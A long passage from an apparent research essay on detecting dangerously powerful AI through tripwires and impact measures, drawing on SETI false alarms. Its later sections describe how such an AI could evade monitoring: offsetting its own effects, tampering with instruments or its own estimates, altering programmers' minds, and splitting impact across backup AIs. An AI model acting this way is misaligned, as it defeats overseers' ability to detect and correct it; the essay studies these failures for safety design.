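Bostock, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed a measure of optimization that treats the world as a causal network, in which each variable depends on certain others. It divides the network into two parts, A and B, and measures how strongly A cancels a small disturbance to a variable in B. It uses neither preferences nor default probabilities.

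The calculation compares three versions of the world. In the first, nothing disturbs B. In the second, one variable in B starts slightly off its original value and everything that depends on it responds, including A. The third has the same disturbance, but A behaves exactly as it did in the first. If w, x and y are the later values of the chosen variable in the three versions, then for a very small disturbance

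Op = −log |(x − w) / (y − w)|

For example, let A be a thermostat, and suppose someone warms the room by one degree. An hour later, the room is 0.1 degrees warmer than it would have been without this disturbance. If the thermostat had not responded, the room would have been 0.8 degrees warmer. The ratio is 1/8, so with logarithms to base 2 the thermostat scores three bits. A part of the world that amplifies disturbances has a negative score.

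In Bostock's simulation of a simple thermostat, doubling the strength of its response doubled the score, and adding large regular swings in temperature left the score unchanged. Bostock also tried the Lorenz system, three linked equations known for chaotic behaviour. At one non-chaotic setting, all three variables settled towards zero, yet the scores were negative for the disturbance Bostock tested. The measure can therefore distinguish a system that settles down from one that a particular part steers. At a chaotic setting, the scores fluctuated wildly.

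Researchers can apply this measure in a simulation, where they can rerun events with part of the world frozen. They can't do that with the solar system, or push Io to see whether something pushes it back. Jupiter's pull on Io's long axis would get a positive score if an analyst counted it as part of A, so a positive score doesn't imply a mind. And an AI that changed Io's spin by mining the moon would not be holding the spin at any particular value, so the measure could miss it.

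### The likelihood ratio

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* identified a deeper fault in using improbability as evidence. Suppose any optimizer present would exert at least 100 bits, and someone observes an outcome worth only ten. The observation is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. This holds even though an outcome at least that good has a probability of only 1 in 1,024 without an optimizer.

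The remedy is to compare how probable the observation is under each explanation. *Agents and Devices* (2018) does this for a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. It calculates how probable the observed outputs would be if the system were an agent pursuing a goal, and how probable they would be if it were a device, meaning a process that simply turns inputs into outputs. It then uses Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

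For a change in Io's spin, the same rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(change | powerful AI) / P(change | no powerful AI)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the change has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a given year without a powerful AI and 10⁻⁶ with one, so the ratio is 1,000. If astronomers previously thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a powerful AI existed, seeing the change raises the odds from 1:999 to 1,000:999, or a probability of about one half.

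The rows of the next table differ only in how probable the change is with an AI. Without an AI, its improbability is about 30 bits in every row.

| Probability without a powerful AI (illustration) | Probability with one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a powerful AI, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.1% |
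| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 0.01% |

The last row might apply if asteroid strikes were the main natural cause and the AI usually deflected asteroids. The starting probability matters just as much. With a ratio of 1,000, a starting probability of one in a million rises to only 0.1%, while one in ten rises to 99%.

The probability of the change without an AI has to account for natural causes and faulty instruments, which astronomers can study. The probability with an AI is much harder to estimate. One could guess that a powerful AI has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to act on Io this year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a reason to, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a change large enough to detect. The product is 10⁻⁶. If all three guesses are ten times too high, the true figure is 10⁻⁹ and the change is no evidence of an AI. If all three are ten times too low, it is 10⁻³ and the change is almost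 conclusive. With so much uncertainty, the change would justify an urgent inquiry but wouldn't establish whether an AI caused it.

Some discoveries would be far less ambiguous than a change in Io's spin. *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, describes explorers on another planet who find a large metal object containing superconducting wires and hundreds of tightly matched gears. They could reasonably infer that it had a maker, even though they would know nothing about the maker's preferences. Matched gears are strong evidence because nature almost never produces them and builders of machines often do. A change in Io's spin is weaker evidence because most powerful agents probably wouldn't cause one, even though nature almost never does. After an alarm, astronomers would therefore learn more by looking for machinery on Io than by measuring the spin more precisely.

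A quantity that is harder to influence makes a better tripwire only if the probability of a change in it falls by a larger factor without a powerful AI than with one. Old starlight fails this test because a change in it is equally likely with or without a powerful AI, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Why silence is weak evidence

If Io's spin stays the same for a year, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 0.999999. The probability of a powerful AI falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,000.001. If the chances of a change were the same every year and the years were independent, about 690,000 years without one would halve the odds.

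An alarm can therefore be strong evidence when it sounds, even though its silence is almost no evidence. The probability astronomers hold before the year begins has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold at its end, weighted by how likely each result is. A jump from 0.1% to 50% has only about two chances in a billion, so a tiny drop in all the other cases is enough to balance it.

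How much we learn from the alarm staying silent depends on its sensitivity, the probability that it sounds if a dangerously powerful system exists. In this illustration, the sensitivity is one in a million. If it were 90%, a year without an alarm would reduce the probability of such a system from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

A longer list would help less than one might expect. A thousand quantities like Io's spin would together have a sensitivity of about 0.1% if the AI's effects on them were independent. The effects probably wouldn't be independent, since an AI with no reason to disturb one moon may well have no reason to disturb the others.

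Sensitivity also depends on the kind of system. An AI maximizing paperclips that had been free to expand for a century would probably have started dismantling moons by now. Finding Jupiter's moon Io undisturbed would be good evidence against such a system, but hardly any evidence against one that had seized control of every government on Earth and had no use for Jupiter's moons.

### How much data would reveal an AI

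Armstrong and Levinstein also use the likelihood ratio in an impact measure based on how strongly data would indicate that an AI had run. In the first version, R is the expected difference between P(g|X, b) and P(g|¬X, b), where X is again the AI's start, b is the background information from before then, and g is the events in some slice of the future. The aim is to make R zero, so that the AI doesn't change the probability of any future.

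That may be impossible, because an ideal reasoner with all the data might always find some trace of the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine giving the reasoner a random sample of the data and gradually enlarging it. The new R is the smallest share of the data, ρ, at which the expected likelihood ratio exceeds ten in either direction. A ratio of ten would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. They acknowledge that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

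To see how the measure behaves, suppose the future consists of a million independent yes-or-no records, each with a 50% chance of "yes" if the AI never starts. The table shows how many records the reasoner needs if the AI changes that chance for every record.

| Chance of "yes" with the AI (illustration) | Records needed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5,758 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 59 | 0.006% |
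| 90% | 5 | 0.0005% |

An AI that changes the world heavily leaves traces almost everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough to detect it, but detecting an AI that changes little takes a much larger sample. A tripwire on Io relies on a record that people choose in advance, so it can miss an AI that has altered nearly everything else.

A rare event can dominate an expected ratio. Suppose that a change in Io has a probability of 10⁻⁶ with the AI and 10⁻¹⁴ without it. The ratio is 100 million if the change happens and about 1 if it doesn't, so the average over futures with the AI is about 101. Yet in 999,999 of every million such futures, Io doesn't change and an observer learns almost nothing. The median ratio would be closer to what the observer should expect to learn.

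The AI's own answer creates another difficulty, since a coherent message is obvious evidence that the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare only worlds that contain the same message, O. If the AI doesn't start, a separate system produces a random message, so O is possible either way. Any further evidence that the AI ran has to come from something else it did. Because the measure now excludes the message, it doesn't make the message any safer.

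### Agents detecting agents

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider how much it matters to know whether the AI started, compared with knowing other facts about the world. They would take a large set of possible goals and calculate how much the AI starting changes the expected success of each. If the AI has a low impact, even the largest change should be small.

Armstrong has tried to measure this kind of importance by comparing agents with one another. Suppose an expansionist agent spreads through space, turning everything it reaches into something it values, and another agent is hidden in its path. Either the expansionist finds the hidden agent, the hidden agent gets in its way, or the hidden agent keeps so quiet that it makes no visible difference to the expansionist's plans. Armstrong concludes that if such an expansionist would consider an agent unimportant, the agent almost certainly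 is.

Nobody would want to build the expansionist, so it stays hypothetical. It would start only if an event with a probability close to zero happened, and the restrained AI just has to estimate what would follow if that event did happen. Designers would require the AI to matter far less than the expansionist. They could also compare the AI with a weak maximizer that people could easily stop, or with a human being, by estimating how much difference one person's death would make.

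The comparison needs some safeguards. An expansionist that wanted staples if the AI ran and paperclips otherwise would rate the AI as very important only because its goal refers to the AI, so designers would have to exclude such goals. The AI might also become important only because the expansionist existed, for example by trying to destroy the expansionist. Armstrong therefore wants the AI's importance to be about the same with and without the expansionist. Armstrong describes the whole idea as underdeveloped.

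Reference agents could also help astronomers work out what sort of agent could have changed Io's spin. A government with large machines on Io could conceivably speed up the spin by one part in a billion. A 1% increase would suggest an agent much closer to Armstrong's expansionist.

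## False alarms

An alarm on the spin of Jupiter's moon Io would be false if it sounded when no dangerously powerful AI was responsible. Chance, a faulty instrument or a wrong forecast might make the spin seem to have changed when it hadn't. Or a rare natural event or ordinary human technology might really have changed it.

False alarms caused by chance rarely last. Every measurement of Io contains many small errors, which usually cancel out. Occasionally they all push the result the same way, but the next measurement will probably look normal. A telescope clock that runs slow, however, makes Io seem to turn too fast every time. A wrong forecast misleads people just as persistently. If astronomers had underestimated the tides that Jupiter raises in Io, ordinary tidal effects would look like a push from outside.

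Alarms caused by people are harder to classify. If the list of monitored quantities included closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, a fraudster with ordinary trading software could trigger an alarm. There would be a real crime to investigate, but it would be a false alarm about AI. If a government had secretly ordered an obedient AI to build machines on Io, the alarm would be good evidence of great power. It would be misleading only if observers concluded that an AI had escaped its makers' control.

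### Testing a billion variables

Scientists often express a deviation in standard deviations, which measure the typical size of the errors. If the errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, a reading will land at least five standard deviations above its forecast by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. This threshold is strict for a single quantity, and particle physicists use it to announce discoveries. But Armstrong and Levinstein discuss lists of up to billions of variables. Testing a billion variables once at this threshold would produce about 290 false alarms, or twice as many if readings that were too low also counted.

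The table assumes that people test every variable once a day and that the errors are normal and independent of one another.

| Number of variables (illustration) | False alarms a year at five standard deviations | Threshold for one false alarm a year, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 105 | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 105,000 | 6.9 |

The threshold rises slowly because the bell curve falls steeply, but raising it makes the alarm less sensitive. A real disturbance of six standard deviations would trigger an alarm set at five about 84% of the time, but one set at 6.9 only about 18% of the time.

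Measuring again usually works better. If people rechecked each suspicious variable the next day and required five standard deviations both times, a billion variables would produce a false alarm about once in 33 years. A real change would still show up if it lasted until the second measurement.

Errors are seldom normally distributed. They tend to have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than the bell curve predicts. Suppose that one reading in a thousand comes from a day when errors are ten times their usual size. This raises the overall standard deviation by only about 5%, so it would be easy to miss. But a billion variables would now produce about 309,000 false alarms per round of tests instead of 290. Limiting them to one a year would require a threshold of about 58 ordinary standard deviations.

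In *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, Smith, Price and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case of false alarms. They used the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to observe Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and several reference objects. Their software logged 4,172,702 signals at least ten times as strong as the noise. Normally distributed noise would exceed ten standard deviations only about once in 10²³ readings, so chance could not have produced these signals. Most were in frequency ranges used by registered transmitters, such as phone networks and satellites.

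Errors are also seldom independent. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them occur together. Suppose that a billion variables fall into a thousand groups of a million, and that all the errors within a group are identical because the readings come from one network of sensors. With normal errors and a threshold of five standard deviations, a daily test would run for nearly ten years on average before raising a false alarm, and would then raise a million at once. Those million alarms would be no better evidence of a takeover than a single alarm, though they might look like proof.

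Armstrong and Levinstein's preference for unrelated variables only partly protects against false alarms. Sewage and starlight have little to do with each other, but measurements of both may rely on the same satellite, clock or software, so a single fault could alter both.

### The limit set by faulty instruments

Rechecking the next day does not rule out a persistent fault. Astronomers infer the spin from instrument readings, so such faults limit how strong the evidence from any alarm can be.

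Let a be the probability that Io's spin really changes in a given year if a powerful AI exists, and n the probability that it changes if none does. Let f be the probability that a fault produces the same reading. Leaving deliberate tampering aside, f is the same with or without an AI. For small probabilities, the likelihood ratio is therefore about

(a + f) / (n + f)

Suppose f is 10⁻⁴. Even if a powerful AI were certain to change the spin and nature never could, the ratio would be only about 10,000. Switching to a quantity even harder to influence wouldn't raise the ratio, because a clock is just as likely to break whether the change it seems to show is difficult or physically impossible.

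With less favorable numbers, the effect of faults is much worse. If a is 10⁻⁶ and n is 10⁻⁹, perfect instruments would give a ratio of 1,000. With f at 10⁻⁴, a fault is a hundred times more likely than an AI to produce the reading, so the ratio falls to 1.01 and the alarm is almost worthless.

Requiring two independent instruments to agree solves much of this problem. If each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of the same misleading fault, the chance that both have it is 10⁻⁸. The last column of the table replaces Io with a quantity that an AI is just as likely to change, but that is a million times less likely to change without an AI.

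| Independent instruments that must agree (illustration) | Likelihood ratio for Io | Likelihood ratio for the harder quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 92 | 101 |
| 3 | 999 | 999,000 |

Choosing a quantity that is harder to influence does not reduce false alarms if only one instrument measures it, and reduces them very little if two do. Adding a second telescope to observe the moon therefore helps more than observing something harder to move.

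But the instruments have to be independent. If they all rely on the same software, and that software has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the false reading in all of them, the ratio can't rise above about 2, no matter how many telescopes astronomers add.

It is also hard to know that f is as low as 10⁻⁴. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, astronomers would need about 30,000 years of observation by similar telescopes without one such fault. In practice they would have to rely on engineering judgement, and engineers may overlook the fault that eventually occurs.

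### Natural objects that looked artificial

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the one field that has long tried to infer technology from remote or massive objects. It hasn't confirmed any alien technology, so its history is evidence about how false alarms arise and how people resolve them, but not about how often such a search would detect a real civilization.

In August 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd flickering signal in the charts from a new radio telescope. *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) uses letters and recollections to reconstruct what happened next. Bell found that the source reappeared whenever the same stars were overhead, which suggested that it was far from Earth. In November the group installed a faster recorder. The source did not appear for almost a month, but around 28 November the recorder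 picked up short pulses about 1.3 seconds apart.

The pulses were extremely regular, seemed to come from something less than about 5,000 kilometres across, and occupied a narrow band of frequencies that swept downwards, as in some military radars. No known natural object behaved like this. Antony Hewish, Bell's supervisor, began to take an artificial origin seriously and devised a test. Aliens would presumably live on a planet, whose motion around its star would make the pulses arrive slightly closer together at some times and further apart at others.

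Hewish looked for this pattern from 11 December to 5 January but didn't find it. Meanwhile, Bell discovered a second source in another part of the sky. Two civilizations seemed unlikely to choose the same strange way of signalling to Earth at the same time. Peter Scheuer, another member of the group, realised that thin gas between the stars could turn an ordinary pulse into a narrow, sweeping one. The group dropped the alien explanation in early January, five or six weeks after first seeing the pulses.

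Hewish did not think of a neutron star, the correct type of object, until the middle of January. By then the group had mostly ruled out aliens by testing whether the source had the features an artificial one should have. People investigating a change in Io could do the same, for example by looking for machinery or unexplained heat there. Although the second pulsar was evidence against aliens, a second disturbed moon would not be evidence against an AI, because one AI could disturb both moons.

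Penny also shows how unprepared the group was for a real discovery. Hewish thought of asking the Royal Society to handle the announcement. Martin Ryle, who led the observatory, suggested, half joking, that they burn the records, because people might otherwise send a reply and attract an invasion. If the response to a tripwire were fixed in advance, people would at least not have to invent one during an alarm.

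The star KIC 8462852, or Tabby's star, has been a puzzle for much longer. Between 2009 and 2013, the Kepler space telescope recorded deep, irregular dips in its brightness. *Evidence for a giant companion orbiting Tabby's star* (Madurga-Favieres, Strøm and colleagues, 2026) reports that one dip of 15% lasted almost a week, and that a later series over 80 days reached about 22%. A giant planet passing in front of the star would block only about 1% of its light. In 2016, Jason Wright and other astronomers noted that a swarm of huge artificial structures could produce such dips. *Astronomical Anomalies* (2023) describes how hundreds of newspapers, blogs, podcasts and documentaries took up the idea while barely mentioning dust as a possible cause.

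Astronomers tested whether artificial structures could explain the dimming of Boyajian's star by measuring the dips in several colours. A solid structure should block all colours equally, while fine dust blocks more blue light than red. Measurements published in 2018 matched dust, which removed the main reason to suspect artificial structures. *Revisiting orbital recurrence in the dimmings of Boyajian's star (KIC 8462852)* (2026) notes that researchers now generally attribute the irregular dips to dust from comets or from fragments of larger bodies. *Sudden extreme obscuration of a Sun-like main-sequence star* (2023) describes another star, ASASSN-21qj, that began to dim in a similar way, and suggests that one or more comets broke up around it.

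Madurga-Favieres and colleagues found a smooth 1.1% dip in the star's brightness in observations from 2019. A giant planet or a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star, might explain the dip. The object's gravity could also be sending comets towards the star. But their estimate of its mass is only 2.3 standard deviations above zero, and normally distributed noise would produce an estimate at least that high about once in a hundred tests. Zhu and Liu (2026), in *The anomalously large transiting planet around Boyajian's star*, note that the object seems 60–70% wider than theory predicts. They suggest that it has a ring, although the data favour this only slightly. They also mention an earlier model that predicted further events in 2021 and 2023, but nobody has reported any.

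Astronomers disagree even about how much the star has slowly faded over many years. *The Eccentric Kozai-Lidov Mechanism as the Cause of Exocomet Transits* (2023) explains that the amount depends on how they interpret old photographic records. A tripwire that used old measurements as its baseline could have the same problem.

This history is a reason not to treat every unexplained change as a sign of an AI. A decade after the dips became famous, astronomers still haven't agreed on a full explanation, but the case for artificial structures is far weaker than it was in 2016. If only a complete natural explanation could cancel an alarm, this one would still be in effect.

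### A radio signal of human origin

The best-known signal from the Parkes observations of Proxima Centauri came from human technology. To remove interference, Smith and colleagues alternated between pointing the telescope at the star for about 30 minutes and at a reference object for five. A signal from the star should disappear when the telescope turns away, while interference from Earth should usually remain. Of more than four million signals, 5,160 passed this test, and only one passed all later checks.

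On 29 April 2019, a radio telescope recorded a signal, later named BLC1, near 982 megahertz. That band is reserved for aircraft navigation, and no transmitter within 1,000 kilometres was registered at the signal's exact frequency. The signal was only a few hertz wide, much narrower than any known natural source can produce. Its frequency also drifted over several hours, as it might if the transmitter were on a rotating planet.

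*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) rules out vehicles, aircraft, satellites and space probes as the source, because none of them would have produced the right drift for long enough. It also reports 36 signals at other frequencies in the recording with the same pattern, and another 27 with its mirror image. All of these signals also appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the star, so they had to be interference.

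BLC1 and three of the lookalikes were separated by multiples of about two megahertz, a common frequency for clocks in electronic devices. The researchers concluded that the signal from such a clock had mixed with other interference and produced copies across the radio band. BLC1 was one of these copies, and it happened to be too weak to detect whenever the telescope looked elsewhere.

That coincidence is less surprising than it sounds, because there may have been hundreds of copies and the software picked the one that most resembled an alien signal. A test that rarely fails on a single signal can easily fail on the most convincing of several million. The same would happen if people investigated only the most extreme reading from a long list of variables.

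The explanation appeared about two and a half years after the observation, and the researchers never identified the device. Repeat observations in November 2020 and spring 2021 found nothing, but this didn't rule out an alien transmitter, which might also have stopped. The recording of the whole radio band settled the question, because a recording of BLC1's frequency alone would not have contained the lookalikes. People monitoring Io would therefore need to keep their raw data and their measurements of other objects, as well as the final figure for its spin.

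Sheikh and colleagues turned their work into a ten-step checklist, and much of it could apply to Io. Astronomers could check that the instruments were working, look for the same shift in other objects, search old records for earlier cases, and measure again with different equipment. The researchers also recommend observing from two sites at the same time when possible. The Parkes telescope and the MeerKAT array in South Africa can both see Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours at a stretch, and interference near one would seldom reach the other.

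### Waste heat and background galaxies

Other searches look for heat instead of messages. A civilization that captured much of a star's light would eventually release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used the WISE satellite to look for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies. No galaxy contained a civilization turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that they could have contained one turning more than 50% into heat, and dust warmed by stars can produce the same glow.

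Finding nothing in this search is fairly strong evidence, because almost any use of that much energy would produce heat the satellite could detect. An undisturbed Io is much weaker evidence.

The survey also shows how common false readings can be in a good catalogue. The researchers began with 202,851 sources, which automatic filters reduced to 75,846. When they looked at images of these, they found that 11,033, about one in seven, were halos, streaks and similar effects from bright stars. The catalogue had not flagged most of them as faulty.

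In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched for partial Dyson spheres, which would capture only some of a star's light. They started with about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. About 320,000 of these had usable detections at the two longest infrared wavelengths observed by the WISE space telescope. After comparing these stars with models of partial Dyson spheres and applying further filters, they had 368 left to inspect by eye. In 328 cases, light from another object had blended with the star's, and other problems ruled out 33 more.

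The remaining seven, which the researchers labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs, small cool stars that rarely have enough warm dust to produce so much infrared light. The researchers warned that it was premature to conclude they had found Dyson spheres. They estimated that light from background galaxies had contaminated the measurements of about two stars in their sample.

Doubts about the candidates appeared almost at once. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G. These were suspicious because red dwarfs seldom give off steady radio waves, while galaxies with active black holes often do. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues explain that sharper radio observations published in 2025 confirmed that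 the source near G was such a galaxy. Their own study of older images found strong signs of contamination in B and C, but nothing obvious in D, E or F.

D and E nevertheless had galaxies behind them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed both stars with the James Webb Space Telescope in 2025 and found a distant, dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each. WISE blurs a point of light across 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths, so it can't separate objects that close together. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing unusual about the stars themselves.

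Two years after the announcement, researchers had good evidence of contamination for five of the seven candidates. They had only suggestive evidence for A and none for F, but Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies may explain all seven.

They also explain why the 2024 estimate was too low. About one star in 90,000 should have a suitable galaxy close enough for WISE to blend their light. Suazo and colleagues multiplied this rate by the roughly 200,000 stars with clear detections at the longest wavelengths, and got about two such cases. But some of those stars had clear detections only because a galaxy had added its light to theirs. Multiplying by all five million stars instead gives about 60, which is too high because other filters would have removed many of these cases. A better estimate would require counts of very faint, dusty galaxies, which astronomers don't yet have.

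The extreme difficulty of building a Dyson sphere did not prevent this mistake, because a galaxy behind the star produced the same reading. Observations with a different telescope settled the question for D and E after further study of old images had not. The error also affected the estimated false-alarm rate. If the people running a tripwire made a similar mistake, they would trust their alarms far too much.

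### Suspects that people can inspect

An alarm about AI would be easier to investigate than one in SETI. Nobody knows whether alien civilizations exist, and nobody can visit them, whereas AI systems do exist, and people build them, supply their electricity and can examine their records. After an alarm about Io, investigators could check the logs of the most capable systems, look for secret data centres and trace unexplained rocket launches. Any machine on Io must have travelled there, unless an AI had discovered new physics.

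Suppose people thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dangerously powerful AI existed, and two independent telescopes then reported a change in Io's spin. With the likelihood ratio of 92 from the earlier illustration, the probability would rise to about 8%. If inspectors then searched for such an AI and found nothing, and their search had a 90% chance of finding one if it existed, the probability would fall to about 0.9%. SETI researchers have no comparable way to check for the agent itself.

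Io would also be easier to study than BLC1, because astronomers could observe it again and a spacecraft could visit it. Measuring the same moon for years would teach them how their instruments usually fail. They would also avoid many of the false alarms that come from picking the strangest object out of millions, although these would return if they monitored a billion other variables as well.

AI makes the task harder in other ways. People and companies use AI for many legitimate purposes, so a real change could have an innocent cause that investigators would find only by asking a company or a government to reveal its plans. People facing a dangerous AI might also have less time than astronomers, who could spend years studying a dimming star without putting anyone in danger. And inspectors can clear only the systems they know about and are allowed to examine, so a secret laboratory could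 still be responsible even if they cleared every known one.

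## How a powerful system could leave the variables unmoved

A tripwire can fail to detect a powerful system. Io's spin might match the forecast because the system has no use for Io, is keeping the moon's spin steady, or has altered the measurements. The system might also spread its influence among many smaller systems, or increase it too slowly for anyone to notice.

### Power without visible change

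A newly elected president gains command of an army, but hardly any physical quantity changes on the day of the election. Barnett uses this example to argue that people judge impact mainly by what someone has become able to do. An AI system could similarly acquire money, computers and influence over officials without affecting anything as remote as Jupiter, and then leave most of that power unused. Monitoring a list of remote quantities would not reveal this power, even if the system had no information about the list.

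The usual reply is to measure a system's ability to cause change instead of the change itself. Attainable utility preservation does this for an agent's own options. *SysAdmin* (2026) is an attempt to measure instrumental power-seeking in leading AI models, meaning the pursuit of power as a means to other goals.

Measures of ability depend on what an agent could do next, so an agent can lower its score by restricting its future actions. In Armstrong's example from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot wants to take a short cut that passes close to a red button, but it incurs a penalty whenever it becomes able to reach the button sooner. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the short cut without penalty.

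The penalty was supposed to limit the robot's ability to press the button, but now it only stops the robot from pressing it. In the same way, an AI could gather great power while committing itself never to use it on the goals the designers chose to test. Measuring its ability to achieve those goals would then miss much of what a list of changes misses.

### Offsetting and forced stasis

Under Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, an AI gets reward u for doing its job and loses μ times its impact R. It can keep R low by changing very little, or by changing a lot and then cancelling the effects on whatever R measures.

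Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the AI would use vast nanotechnology to keep the variables unmoved. He added that weighting some variables more than others would not help.

Yudkowsky later gave several examples of what such an AI might do. One that cured cancer would lower the death rate, so it might kill enough people to bring the rate back up. One that painted every car pink might obscure people's vision so that they didn't notice. This is offsetting, in which the AI cancels the consequences of its own work, including the ones the work was meant to produce.

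A stasis incentive gives the AI a reason to control things outside its job. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It might set up a weather-control system so that its later actions don't disturb the weather, or spread across galaxies to keep everything there on its expected course.

Offsetting also occurs in very simple agents. Some of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and brings a penalty at every step. Once the agent has collected its reward for the rescue, it can end the penalty by letting the vase break.

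They also built a small world in which a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touched the dish. When the penalties were based on comparing the world with its starting state, two of the three kinds led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both problems. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proves that comparison with a default policy removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, where an action always has the same result. But it is often unclear which default policy to choose.

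These worlds show that the way the penalty is calculated can be enough to create the incentive, even without great intelligence or ill will. They are far too small to show whether an AI would try to control a planet.

### Why the AI might do nothing instead

Christiano replied that the AI could do nothing instead. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, any plan with a penalty μR above 1 scores worse than doing nothing.

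Suppose an AI can do its whole job, earning u = 1, with side effects that carry a penalty of 0.3. Its score is 0.7. If it could suppress all those side effects with machinery that carried a penalty of only 0.05, it would score 0.95, and Yudkowsky would be right. If the penalty for the machinery were 2, the score would be −1, and the AI would do the job in the ordinary way. So the outcome depends on whether R includes a penalty for the machinery that keeps the other variables unmoved.

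Armstrong agreed that forced stasis was a danger if none of the variables responded to the nanotechnology and the penalty averaged the deviations. He proposed counting the largest deviation at any moment instead, but admitted that this would not protect against some kinds of "miracle science".

Christiano's reply also works only if the AI incurs almost no penalty for doing nothing. The commenter wedrifid doubted this, because if an AI switched itself off, its disappointed makers might build another with different restrictions, and the first AI would have no control over what the second one did. Another commenter answered that Armstrong's baseline already deals with this. In the comparison world, a random event replaces the AI's output with a blank. If the AI chooses to produce a blank, and somebody destroys all traces of its reasoning, people see the same thing in both worlds and react in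 the same way.

That answer works well for an AI that has yet to produce anything, but less well for one that has been running a factory for a year, because stopping now would not give people the world in which it never started. Christiano has therefore shown that not every penalty on change forces stasis, but designers would still have to find one that doesn't.

Barnett objects that a measure which gives an AI a reason to exert great power hardly sounds like an impact measure. This is a sensible test for any proposed measure. A list of variables can fail it, but failing it doesn't show designers what to measure instead.

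Changes to hard-to-influence quantities are also hard to undo. A system that had sped up Io's rotation would have to remove as much angular momentum as it had added to return the moon to its forecast spin, and the machinery for doing so might be visible. But a system that had never disturbed Io would not have to do anything to keep Io's spin on forecast.

### Altered readings

Armstrong accepted in 2012 that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing GDP or the number of lolcats people view. He thought it more plausible that the AI would leave the measurements of these things unchanged.

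A commenter described two ways this could happen. The AI could tamper with the sensor, or it could change itself to believe that the sensor had the right value. Armstrong replied that the AI needs a good enough picture of the world for its beliefs to be about iron or air pressure instead of sensor readings. He conceded that the method would probably fail without one.

False beliefs are most dangerous when the measure is used as a penalty, because the AI calculates R from its own probability estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that modifies the part of itself that produces these estimates. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment. If designers had loosely defined the estimates as the output of a particular box, the AI could satisfy the definition by physically altering the box. Changing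 how it processed incoming data might have a similar effect.

An outside alarm depends on people's instruments instead. Requiring several telescopes to agree greatly reduces false alarms, as long as their faults are independent. It also makes the alarm easier to silence, because a system has to alter only one telescope. The table assumes that each of three instruments has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a misleading fault, and that a system that has changed Io has an independent 50% chance of hiding the change from each one.

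| Rule for sounding the alarm (illustration) | Chance of a false alarm from faults | Chance that the alarm sounds after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| All three instruments report a change | 1 in a trillion | 12.5% |
| At least two report a change | 3 in 100 million | 50% |
| At least one reports a change | 3 in 10,000 | 87.5% |

The alarm rule that works best against instrument faults is also the least effective against tampering. People could compromise by inspecting the instruments whenever they disagree and raising the full alarm only when at least two show a change.

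None of these rules helps much if a system can alter all three instruments through the same network, so quantities that many groups can observe with separate equipment are better choices. Astronomers in several countries can study Io, for example, while a country's GDP figure usually comes from one statistics office.

### Many systems, each with a small effect

If either of two AIs would do the work without the other, both can conclude that their own impact is almost nil. Yudkowsky adds that an AI might create this situation by building a backup during its first task. The backup seems harmless because the two AIs together do only what the first would have done alone. On the second task, each can argue that the other would have done the work anyway.

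Armstrong and Levinstein show how designers could use a related effect deliberately. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would not help deflect it, because saving the planet would have a very large impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob, which each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser.

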